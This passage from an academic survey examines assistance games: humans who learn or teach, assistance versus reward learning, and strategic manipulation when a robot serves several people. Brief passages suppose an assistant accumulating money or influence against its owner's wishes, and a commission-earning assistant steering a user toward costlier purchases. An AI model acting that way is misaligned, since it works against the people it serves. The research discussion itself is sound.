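The remedies are partial, but Milli and colleagues worked out how the assistant's deference changes with a person's mistakes and with its own errors about that person. This went further than restricting the off-switch theorem to perfectly rational people. It is mathematical progress, although all the results come from models.

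### A person who is still learning her own tastes

Someone who keeps rearranging her desk to see what suits her does not know θ, and an assistant that copies her current arrangement may lock in a preference she was only trying out. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modelled this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, using a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with different unknown payout rates. She must divide her time between trying them and playing the best one so far. In the assistive version, she names an arm in each round, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and only she sees the payout. Regret is the payout the pair lose by not always pulling the best arm.

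If the person already knows the best arm and only makes random mistakes, the assistant can easily help her by pulling the arm she has named most often. The expected regret then stays finite however long they play. A method that must learn the payouts from scratch cannot guarantee this, because its regret grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same simple assistant can fail badly with a person who is still learning. If she always names the arm with the best average payout so far, a few unlucky early pulls can lead her to name an arm that isn't the best. The assistant then pulls her usual choice, so she never sees the evidence that would change her mind, and the pair can stay on the wrong arm permanently. An assistant that allows for her learning can avoid this by trying every arm occasionally, and less often over time. Chan and colleagues proved that some such assistant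 brings the average regret down to zero, provided that she names the arm with the best average more often than any other.

Their most surprising result is that a person who learns worse on her own can be a better partner for the assistant. Suppose each pull pays either 1 or 0, and she stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. Alone, she does poorly however long she plays, because she abandons even the best arm whenever it fails to pay. But her next choice always reveals whether the last pull paid, so the assistant can choose arms as if it saw the payouts itself, and the pair can match the best possible regret. More generally, the assistant can't reliably pick the best arm unless her choices carry enough information about which arm that is.

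Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist several simulated people over 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her learning | Assistant assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
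| Each arm in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored learning left four of the five learners worse off. Even an assistant with the right model of learning slightly hurt the nearly optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. The wrong model could be almost as harmful as no model. For example, a person who favours the arm with the best average lost 2.18 when the assistant expected her to choose arms in proportion to their chances.

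Nothing in the 2016 game suggested that a poor learner could make a good partner, so the shift has a new consequence as well as removing the original problem. The result depends on the assistant being able to intercept the person's choices. In versions where the arms she chooses are actually pulled, switching after every loss reduces the pair's reward, which makes the strategy much less attractive. Chan and colleagues also point out that they used simple algorithms in place of people throughout. An experiment with volunteers could test whether assistants do better with people whose choices reveal more, but nobody has yet confirmed this prediction.

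### Biases that the assistant has to discover

In the work described so far, the assistant usually knows the person's decision rule but not her goals. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), it is unsure of both. The assistant gives advice and leaves the decision to her. She might be an architect who knows how to design a house but can't write down exactly what would make one good for a new client. In the model, she chooses the best step she can think of, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that rises with how much better it looks to her. A bias, such as a mistaken picture of the problem, can make her reject good advice. The assistant learns about her goals and biases jointly from her responses.

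In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, this assistant earned more for the person than systems that learned a reward function and then took over. It also did better than an assistant that ignored her biases, but that result is close to a restatement of the reason for the change. De Peuter and Kaski draw one further conclusion, that an adviser unsure of the person's goals can be bolder than an assistant that acts for her, because she can reject bad advice.

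Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, in a result De Peuter and Kaski cite, that such an assistant cannot always tell a person's biases from her goals by observing her. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and her moves fit both explanations. The assistant therefore needs a prior assumption about how people go wrong. De Peuter and Kaski build one into their decision rule, while later researchers learned a model of human behavior from Minecraft players.

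De Peuter and Kaski also mention a 2021 finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that biases can make a person's behaviour more informative about what she wants. This finding is less expected than anything in the advice experiments, and it is consistent with the case of the bad learner who makes a good partner.

### Reading actions as lessons

In the human models above, the person follows fixed rules. She may react to the assistant, but she never chooses an action in order to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person who is imperfectly rational but still chooses actions to teach the assistant.

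Fisac and colleagues model a human who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward she can expect the pair to earn after that action, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. Q includes the effect of her action on the assistant's belief about θ, so she teaches whenever a better-informed assistant would be worth more to her. The assistant calculates how likely she would be to take the action it saw under each possible θ, and updates its belief. Her rule for choosing actions and the assistant's rule for interpreting them depend on each other, because the value of an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the assistant needs to know that value to interpret the action correctly. A pair of rules that are consistent with each other is called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, and Fisac and colleagues compute one by working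 backwards from the end of the game.

In their kitchen example, a person wants soup, but her assistant at first expects salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, learns too little from this and never works out what she wants. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes she is aware of what it can learn from her, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. It concludes that she wants soup and helps her make it.

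With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal assistant paired with an expert who ignored it. With a very noisy human, the figures were 29% and 24%. We can infer little about real people from these results, because the simulated human in the pragmatic pair followed exactly the rule that her assistant expected.

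There may also be more than one equilibrium, so the coordination problem of 2016 remains. A person who presses a blue button could want either a blue object or a red one, and Fisac and colleagues can only suggest that people usually settle on the most obvious convention. Their model does make a falsifiable prediction, that assistants that expect people to teach them should understand real people better than assistants that don't.

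### Do people teach?

The best early evidence appeared at the same 2016 conference as CIRL. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did afterwards, when the partner would see their moves but not know the goal. Several routes to a goal were equally short, but some of them could also have been routes to a different goal.

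For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people approached from the more revealing side. People who were showing took that side in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model had not predicted.

A second experiment, again with 60 people, used coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions, and reaching the end earned 10 points. People in the showing group knew that somebody else would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. They visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. A standard inverse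 reinforcement learning algorithm also recovered the true rewards more accurately from their routes, even though it did not allow for teaching.

This is a world result, and it supports the forecast that people depart from expert performance when somebody is learning from them. The support is limited because the learners were other people and the participants were not experienced users of a learning machine. Ho and colleagues also took their predictions from Bayesian models of how teachers choose examples, and cited CIRL only as related work. Research on teaching predicted the result independently of the game and in more detail, so the game can't be given sole credit.

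More importantly, people in these experiments gave up almost no reward by teaching. Safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups in the second experiment won the same total reward. Neither experiment tested the 2016 paper's prediction that people would give up reward to inform a machine.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) gives a reason for doubt, because people who had to teach by demonstration in a game with scores mostly just played for the highest score. Their totals up to the last opportunity for teaching did not differ detectably from those of people playing alone (p = 0.35). The few rounds in which they did worse showed no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to reveal its value. The two studies used different tasks, so whether teaching lowers the score may not explain why their results differ, but together they suggest that people teach much more often when it doesn't.

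### Assistants that expect to be taught

Even if people teach, an assistant may not gain by assuming that they do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that mistaking somebody who is only doing the task for a teacher is at least as bad as the reverse in every game where both players share a payoff.

The proof takes three comparisons. By definition, a pragmatic assistant is the best partner for a teacher, so a literal one can't do better with her. Also by definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal assistant as a person who just does the task would. And a literal assistant is the best partner for a person who just does the task, so a pragmatic one can't do better with that person. The four pairings can therefore be ranked, from a pragmatic assistant with a teacher at the top to a pragmatic assistant with a person who just does the task at the bottom.

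Milli and Dragan then ran both kinds of assistant on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and measured how often each identified the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem implies, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the teachers, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant should have been clearly more accurate there, and it was more accurate when simulated teachers replaced the real ones.

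This is partly because people vary. The teaching model fitted only 70.0% of the people in the showing group better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model fitted 89.7% of the other group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal assistant, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

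Giving the pragmatic assistant a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another, and a model can get this comparison right even when it is wrong about how common the action is.

The test involved only about 30 teachers and one kind of grid, and the assistants only watched, whereas the assistant in Fisac and colleagues' game acts while the person is still teaching. But the test is the most direct check so far on whether assistants should expect real people to teach, and it showed no benefit from expecting them to.

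In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answered with a case in which literal assistants fail badly. A person and an assistant are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each of them will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A has to place hers at the side, whereas one who wants B can place it in either position. If the assistant initially gives A a probability of b, then after seeing a block at the side, a literal assistant raises this to

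b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the assistant still expects B and puts its block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the assistant is certain she wants B. She cannot get shape A, however carefully she acts.

A pragmatic assistant assumes that she anticipates these reactions. If she wanted B, the top would be her safer choice because it removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game exactly, provided that every goal has its own distinct signals and signalling doesn't reduce her reward. Their algorithm is fast, whereas computing the 2017 equilibrium is usually impractical. But the reasoning demands a lot of the person. In the hard case, it works only because she allows for occasional slips by a literal assistant. The rarer she expects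 those slips to be, the smaller the difference between her options, and the more precisely she has to choose.

They accept that pragmatic assistants may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argue that such assistants still give a person more control over the outcome. Their own example shows what this control can cost. Suppose that one person in five wants A, matching the assistant's initial belief. The chances of building the right shape are then:

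| | She teaches | She only does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 100% | 60% |
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |

The 60% arises because a person who wants B and isn't thinking about signals will place her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant will then build A. The pragmatic assistant does better only if more than half of all users teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, so their work doesn't show whether that many real users would.

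### Predictions and repairs

The five changes to the human model score as follows on the questions that matter most for Lakatos's test:

| Change | Main new consequence | Test with real people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders may be mistaken (2017) | Missing features make an assistant too disobedient | None | Mathematical progress |
| She teaches and the assistant expects it (2017) | Assistants that expect teaching understand people better | No benefit found | Theoretically progressive, but not confirmed |
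| She is still learning her tastes (2019) | A worse learner can be a better partner | None | Mathematical progress |
| Her biases are unknown (2022) | An unsure adviser can be bolder than an assistant that acts | None | Mostly repair |
| Teaching in one round (2026) | Literal assistants can leave her no way to correct them | None | Mathematical progress in a narrow class of games |

The 2017 teaching model was the riskiest of these changes, and its poor result shouldn't rank it below those that nobody has tested on people. In the table, only this model and its one-round successor keep the whole 2016 core. In the work on orders, learning and biases, the person does not choose her actions with the assistant's beliefs in mind, so these models are closer to the 2014 helper than to the 2016 game. Of these, the bandit is closest to the core because it at least shows which ways of choosing would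 make her easier to help. On the narrow definition of the programme, some of the most useful results about imperfect people don't fully belong to it, and the part that clearly does belong has not yet been shown to help an assistant understand anybody.

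## The argument that assistance beats reward learning

Most systems that learn from people use reward learning, in which they first estimate a reward function from human feedback and then maximise the estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assistant in an assistance game should do better, because it can learn and act at the same time and plan each with the other in mind. Shah and colleagues compared the game with its main rival, whereas the work on imperfect people had changed the game to remove a weakness.

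Rohin Shah, the first author, said on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that the idea was largely not his own. He credited it to the 2016 game and to the model of a helper that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proposed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. He said his own aim was to explain why these models were better than the alternatives.

### Two ways to use feedback

A reward learner has two modules. One interacts with the person, for example by asking her questions, and produces a guess about θ, which can be a probability distribution. The other takes this guess and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. If the learner asks k questions, q₁ to qₖ, and receives answers c₁ to cₖ, its designer needs a rule for choosing the questions and a function f that turns the answers into behaviour:

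policy = f(q₁, c₁, …, qₖ, cₖ)

Once f has produced the policy, the system learns nothing more about θ. An assistant, by contrast, uses a single policy to choose each action based on everything it has seen so far. Asking a question is one of its possible actions, and the person keeps acting in the same environment in ways that depend on θ.

Assistants and reward learners can both be uncertain about θ. A reward learner can consider several values of θ and maximise the average reward over them, or it can be cautious and maximise the reward in a bad case. But it cannot plan on learning more about θ later.

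Shah also distinguished between how designers train a system and what the system does once it is running. On his account, designers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant. A chatbot trained with RLHF that asks sensible questions is therefore not evidence against his argument.

### The assistance POMDP

In the 2016 game, the human and the assistant both choose policies. The assistance problem becomes simpler if the human's policy is fixed and known. Write π(h | s, θ) for the probability that she takes action h in state s when her reward parameter is θ. The assistant then faces a POMDP in which the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and it can see s but not θ. If it takes action a, the probability that the world moves to s′ is

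P(s′ | s, θ, a) = Σₕ π(h | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, h, a),

where the sum runs over everything she might do. After seeing her take action h, the assistant multiplies its probability for each θ by π(h | s, θ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Her behaviour has become part of the way the world works, and it carries information because it depends on θ.

Fixing the human's policy avoids the worst feature of the 2016 reduction, the coordinator's exponentially long list of options, because the assistant chooses only among its own actions. Malik and colleagues had earlier tackled the same problem while keeping the human as a player. Fixing her policy is easier, but she can then no longer choose how to behave based on how the assistant will interpret it.

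Shah and colleagues proved that assistance is equivalent to reward learning under two restrictions. The problem must be communicative, meaning that the person contributes only by answering questions, and it must have two phases, with all the questions coming before any other actions.

An optimal assistant must do at least as well on average as the best reward learner facing the same problem, because it is free to ask all its questions first and then act. No experiment is needed to show this. The comparison is only interesting if mixing questions with actions lets the assistant do better.

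### A pie for someone who is out

Alice wants an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, but the robot doesn't know which and can't reach her at the office. All three need the same crust, so an assistant makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants, and adds it. The plan depends on an answer that the assistant doesn't have yet but expects to get.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this is worth. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings. The right pie is worth 12 to her and a wrong one 3, less 1 for each hour before the pie is ready and 0.5 for each question she answers. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another. Alice will be home in an hour.

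| What the robot does | Average value of the pie | Cost of time | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a filling and starts at once | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Waits for Alice, asks, then makes the whole pie | 12 | 3 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Makes the crust, asks, then adds the filling | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A reward learner can follow either plan in the top two rows. Only an assistant can follow the plan in the bottom row, but its lead over a patient reward learner is just the hour it saves by working while Alice is out. If Alice answered her phone at the office, a reward learner could ask her at the start and would also score 9.5. The assistant's advantage therefore depends on the person being unreachable at the start, some useful work being possible without her, and delay lowering the score.

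*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a general version of this situation, in which an agent will learn the true reward function after a certain time and can learn nothing about it before then. The best policy balances the reward the agent expects to earn against its ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be true. Making a crust is a good start on any of the three pies, but filling it with apples makes it a good start on only one. The same reasoning could lead a more capable assistant to gather money or influence while it waits, since these are useful for almost any goal, and its owner might not want that.

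### Questions that can wait

Reward learners can also use active learning, in which a system chooses its own questions, but Shah objects that they have to ask too early. He imagined a household robot that begins sensibly by asking when its owner likes to have dinner, then asks what colour she would paint her house, and finally where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer reveals something about θ, but most will never affect what the robot does.

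A good designer can fix part of this by scoring each question by how much the answer should improve the robot's later decisions. Even then, a reward learner has to decide what to ask before it knows which situations will come up. Suppose there are 100 unusual situations, each with a 1% chance of arising. Knowing the owner's wishes adds 10 points when one arises, and each question subtracts 0.5. An answer given in advance adds only 0.1 points on average, so the best reward learner asks nothing and gains nothing. Asking about all 100 situations would lose 40 points on average. An assistant asks only when a situation arises. On average one does, so the assistant gains 9.5 points.

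This advantage is much larger than the one in the pie example, and it seems more likely to matter in practice, because people have too many wishes about rare events to collect beforehand. The advantage disappears if the person can't be reached when the rare event happens.

### Learning by watching Alice bake

An assistant can also learn from things a person does for her own purposes. In another of Shah's kitchen examples, the robot puts dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is obviously useful, while Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot sees this and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

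Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, Alice is equally likely to be making a pie or a cake, and that she would pick up the rolling pin with probability 0.6 if she were making a pie and 0.1 if she were making a cake. When she picks it up, the probability of a pie rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If getting out the pie dish is worth 1 when she is making a pie and −2 when she isn't, the robot should fetch it once the probability of a pie exceeds two thirds. The robot should therefore leave the dish in the cupboard until she picks up the rolling pin, and then fetch it.

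A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would make the same inference about the rolling pin. But in the usual set-up, as Shah described it, the robot watches a complete demonstration in one episode and acts in another, so it could help only with the next pie. The assistant can help with the current pie if it has enough information about kitchens and about what Alice is likely to want.

*Learning Robot Objectives* had already tried something similar with robots. It treated a person's physical interventions as evidence about θ, so that a robot could learn during a task to move closer to the table. The problem was again a POMDP, but no solver was fast enough to use in real time, so the robot ran an approximation based on learning from demonstration.

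This argument depends on the robot's model of the human. If Alice is still deciding what to bake, the rolling pin is weaker evidence of what she wants than the robot assumes. Chan and colleagues found, in a bandit setting, that an assistant can do worse than no assistant if it ignores the fact that the person is still learning.

### What the argument leaves out

Shah acknowledged that the argument concerns perfect agents. He and his colleagues defined a mathematical problem and asked whether its optimal solution is what people want, without considering how anyone would build a system that finds it. Finding it is hard because the assistant has to track the probability of every possible reward function. Just 20 yes-or-no preferences give more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and the assistant also has to plan for how its beliefs might change. Shah had no plans for further technical research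 on the problem, although he still thought AI systems should reason this way.

More recent theory helps somewhat. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that the same two players repeat over many rounds, with preferences that may change. In each round, both players act once, and the assistant then sees the reward. This is a different problem from Alice's kitchen, where the robot must plan several steps ahead and never observes how much she likes the pie.

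### Could a reward learner catch up?

Reward learning still falls short when the system alternates between asking questions and acting, because the two modules don't share information. Shah said people suggested alternating so often that he and his colleagues included it to show why it fails. When the acting module has finished the crust, it has no information that Alice is about to come home and answer a question, so it adds a guessed filling. The system then scores 4 unless the next round of questions happens to begin at exactly the right moment.

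A better approximation updates its beliefs after every observation and takes the action that looks best on average over the remaining goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a standard method of this kind, QMDP, to help a simulated person with tasks such as unlocking doors. The assistant misjudged the goal in only one of the door-and-key problems. It failed on that problem, while a variant that picked a goal at random in proportion to its beliefs sometimes helped.

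QMDP would handle much of the pie problem. It makes the crust first, because every pie needs one, and then waits, because it values each action as if θ will be revealed immediately afterwards. If Alice comes home and says she wants cherry, QMDP does as well as the full assistant. But if she has to be asked, QMDP keeps waiting. Waiting another five minutes lowers the value by about 0.08 and asking lowers it by 0.5, and QMDP assumes it will learn the answer either way. The alternating learner plans as if it will learn nothing more, QMDP plans as if it will learn everything after its next action, and only the full assistant plans for the information it is likely to get.

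Designers can patch these failures too. A reward learner that stops to ask whenever it meets a situation it has no answer for would gain the same 9.5 as the assistant in the example with 100 rare events. Another patch could signal to the acting module when answers are due. But each patch passes information between learning and acting, and Shah says the benefits come from integrating the two. A reward learner with enough patches would be an assistant. So his claim holds by definition for systems that keep the two modules apart. The practical question is how much a simpler approximation loses, which in these invented examples is often little.

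### New prediction or old model?

There is a case for calling this a redescription. Shah himself remarked that the idea wasn't new. The helper in Fern and colleagues' work faced the same hidden goal and the same kind of human, and it already had a reason to ask questions. If it planned optimally, it would also keep its options open while it waited and learn from whatever it saw. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, a paper from outside the programme, objected that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when people are least sure what information would help. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which compared assistance with supervised fine-tuning in Minecraft, cites the work of 2014, 2016 and 2020 together as a single paradigm. The kitchen examples also look chosen to suit the argument, since Alice is out when a reward learner would need to ask.

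On the other side, the 2016 examples kept learning and acting in separate phases, which Shah and colleagues identify with reward learning. In 2020 they worked out what the game implies when the phases mix. They also showed that reward learning is a special case of assistance and identified the restrictions that make it one, neither of which was obvious from the 2016 definition. Their result also leads to predictions that could fail in practice. Given the same human model and the same chance to ask questions, a system that mixes the phases should do more useful work before it gets an answer and ask people fewer questions about situations that never arise.

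The equivalence is the strongest part of this case and counts as mathematical progress. The behaviours count for much less. They follow from the shared payoff and the hidden θ once the assistant plans optimally, so Shah and colleagues didn't have to build them into the simulated people. But the behaviours don't depend on the human being a player, which is part of the programme's core, and fixing her policy removes that part.

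The work also made no empirical progress, because its demonstrations were small simulations without real people. A fair test would need real people and a stronger baseline than the strict two-phase learner, such as a learner that asks whenever it meets something unfamiliar. If people were no better off with the full assistant than with that baseline, the theorem would still hold, but engineers would have little reason to build in the extra planning.

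## Several humans, and payoffs that differ

Alice's robot had only Alice to please. If she shared it with someone who wanted different things, the robot would have to compromise, and each person could try to influence the compromise in their own favor. The 2016 paper listed a game with several humans as future work, and two papers in 2020 introduced one.

### Why a second human breaks the shared payoff

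*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) gives the robot N humans to serve, each with a reward function that the robot can't see. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, usually the sum, while each human tries to maximise her own. In the 2016 game, a human had nothing to gain by misleading the robot, because they had the same payoff. Here the robot's payoff differs from hers when another human wants something different. Game theorists call a game general-sum when the players' payoffs can differ in this way.

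Suppose Ann wants a room at 20 degrees and Bob wants it at 24. The robot watches each set the thermostat and then keeps the room at the average. If both are honest, it chooses 22. But if Ann sets 16, the average is 20, which is what she wants. Bob can answer by setting 32, and Ann by setting 8. By then the robot is learning very little about the temperature either of them likes.

### Gibbard's theorem

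The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every way of making a collective decision is open to this kind of manipulation. His proof covers rules that take one choice from each person and, without using chance, produce one of at least three possible outcomes. Such a rule is straightforward if each person, whatever she wants, has a choice that serves her at least as well as any other, no matter what the rest do. Gibbard showed that the only straightforward rules are dictatorships, in which one person's choice settles the outcome. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance, showing that a straightforward one must be equivalent to a lottery over procedures, each of which either lets one person decide alone or allows only two outcomes.

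Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem by treating each demonstration as a vote. In a finite world with a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many routes that a human can demonstrate or a robot can follow. Any method of learning from several people is then a rule that turns their routes into a route for the robot, so the theorem applies whatever algorithm the robot runs. The main condition is that the humans care much more about what the robot does afterwards than about the demonstration itself.

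A rule that people can manipulate in theory may still be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie takes too much computation. In December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, ruled out this defence for a common family of methods. These methods look for a reward function whose best behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. If a human wants the robot to end up with features φ*, her own demonstration should have features as close as possible to

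N·φ* − (the sum of the other humans' features).

If there are two humans, the target is 20 and the other human is at 24, this gives 2 × 20 − 24 = 16, which was Ann's thermostat setting. On a map, there may be no route with exactly the right features, but an algorithm can find the best available lie in polynomial time.

A human does not always gain by lying. In a simulated gridworld in the July paper, one human gave three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. She did best by taking her ordinary best route when the other human cared only about the first feature, but a misleading route was better for her when the other cared only about the third.

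### Demonstrations that cost something

Gibbard's theorem is less of an obstacle if a demonstration is real work whose results the demonstrator has to live with. Fickinger and colleagues built the bandit apprentice game around this idea. Several humans and a robot share a row of slot-machine arms. Each human knows what every arm pays her, and her payoffs across the arms add up to 1. At each step, the robot either lets one of the humans pull an arm or pulls one itself. It sees which arm a human pulls but not what she gets, and its goal is to maximize the group's total payoff.

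Chan and colleagues had found that a single person who knows her best arm is easy to assist. With several humans, the robot can fail even if they are all honest and never make mistakes. Take these payoffs, which come from a footnote in the December paper:

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Arm B is best for the group, but Ann always pulls A and Bob always pulls C, just as they would if B were worthless to both. The robot therefore can't tell from their pulls whether B is best or worthless, and if it settles on A or C, it loses 0.2 on every pull from then on.

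Now suppose Ann is strategic. Each human first makes the same number of pulls, and the robot counts the arm each one pulls most often as that person's vote. The robot then makes one pull, choosing the arm with the most votes and breaking ties in the fixed order B, C, A. If Ann votes honestly for A, her vote ties with Bob's vote for C, so the robot pulls C and she gets nothing from that pull. If she votes for B, the robot pulls B and she gets 0.4.

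Each misleading pull costs her 0.2, because she earns 0.4 from B instead of 0.6 from A. To change her vote she has to mislead in more than half of her pulls, so the lie becomes more expensive as the demonstration gets longer:

| Pulls by each human | Misleading pulls Ann needs | What they cost her | What she gains from the robot | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
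| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With five pulls each, people do better for themselves by being honest, but the group does worse. Ann's lie had led the robot to B, with a total payoff of 0.8, and once she is honest the robot goes back to C, with a total of 0.6. People reveal their favourites when lying lowers their own payoff, but in this case the robot needed to know their second choices.

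If a coin toss had settled ties, Ann would have been honest from the start, since an even chance of A or C is worth 0.3 to her and an even chance of B or C only 0.2. This rule is one of Gibbard's exceptions because, with two voters, the coin picks which of them decides.

Fickinger and colleagues proved a general version of the result. Let R be what a human's favourite arm pays her and Δ the gap between that and her next-best payoff. To change her vote, she has to pull worse arms in at least half of her T pulls, which costs her at least ΔT/2. The robot's one pull can never repay more than R. So lying cannot pay if

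T > 2R/Δ.

For Ann the right-hand side is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, so seven pulls are enough regardless of what Bob does or how the robot breaks ties. Voting by most-pulled arm is then safe from manipulation, even though it is not a dictatorship and does not limit the robot to two arms.

The weak point is that the robot acts only once. If it pulled 100 times after the demonstrations, Ann would gain 40 from lying instead of 0.4, and lying would benefit her until each human had made about 400 pulls. The robot would then save people little effort, because it could trust them only if each made four times as many pulls as it did.

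Even a cheap demonstration removes some of the temptation, as a vote among three people and three arms shows. Suppose that the robot settles ties at random and that u₁ and u₂ are a voter's payoffs from her first and second choices. A lie can help her only when the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice is worth u₂. If her demonstration has no effect on her own payoff, she should lie when u₂ > 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible payoffs. If it counts as much as the robot's pull, she should lie only when

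2u₂ > u₁ + 1/3,

which is true of a ninth. The December paper gives both fractions. The July paper puts the reduction at one ninth, but the two inequalities make it two ninths.

### The collegial mechanism

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if the humans earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Each human chooses her demonstration to maximise

β × (her reward from the demonstration) + (her expected reward from what the robot does next),

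where β is the weight she gives to the demonstration. If all rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, they state, every mechanism is straightforward once β > M. The reasoning is simple when everybody acts once. A dishonest demonstration loses the human at least 1, which counts β times, and the robot's action can pay her back at most M. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anybody's best reward and her next best.

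This is a strong form of incentive compatibility, the property that people do best by being honest. It holds whatever the other humans do and whatever rule the robot uses to combine the demonstrations. Gibbard's theorem no longer applies, because people now care about how they vote as well as who wins.

The condition is demanding, though. As a human nears indifference between her two best options, γ shrinks and the required β grows without limit. M caps the reward from a single step, so the threshold presumably has to rise with the number of steps the robot takes, but the paper gives no proof that would settle this. A human with two equally good demonstrations can still choose between them strategically. In the paper's gridworld simulation, the strategic human had reason to be honest only when β was above 100.

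The December paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its tweets. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for its author. Their argument is plausible, but it is a guess about a case that was already well known.

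Both papers also describe a way to find compromises like arm B. The robot keeps returning to each human but carries out only choices she hasn't made before. An impatient human will then work through the arms from best to worst, which reveals her whole ranking. An arm scores 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. Half the time the robot then chooses an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it chooses one with probability proportional to its total score. For Ann and Bob this gives an expected total of about 0.66, better than the 0.6 from either favourite but well short of arm B's 0.8. With m arms, the best possible total can exceed the expected one by a factor of order √(m log m).

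### An assistant with a payoff of its own

In all these games, the robot's payoff is the sum of the humans' payoffs. Payoffs would also differ if the assistant had interests of its own or served those of the company that built it. If a shopping assistant earns commission and learns how badly Ann needs a coat, it can steer her towards a more expensive one. She then has a reason to hide what she wants, even though she is its only user. Fickinger and colleagues noticed such a conflict in the chatbot Tay, whose creators wanted it to talk like a normal person while its users wanted entertainment, but they concentrated on manipulation by users.

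Nobody appears to have developed an assistance game in which the assistant has its own payoff. The nearest research infers players' rewards from their behaviour in general-sum games, including leader–follower games, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, but it does not design an assistant for either player. Giving the assistant its own payoff would abandon the shared payoff entirely, so the game would fall outside the narrow core and be closer to the principal–agent problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had distinguished from their own problem.

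### Annotators with something to gain

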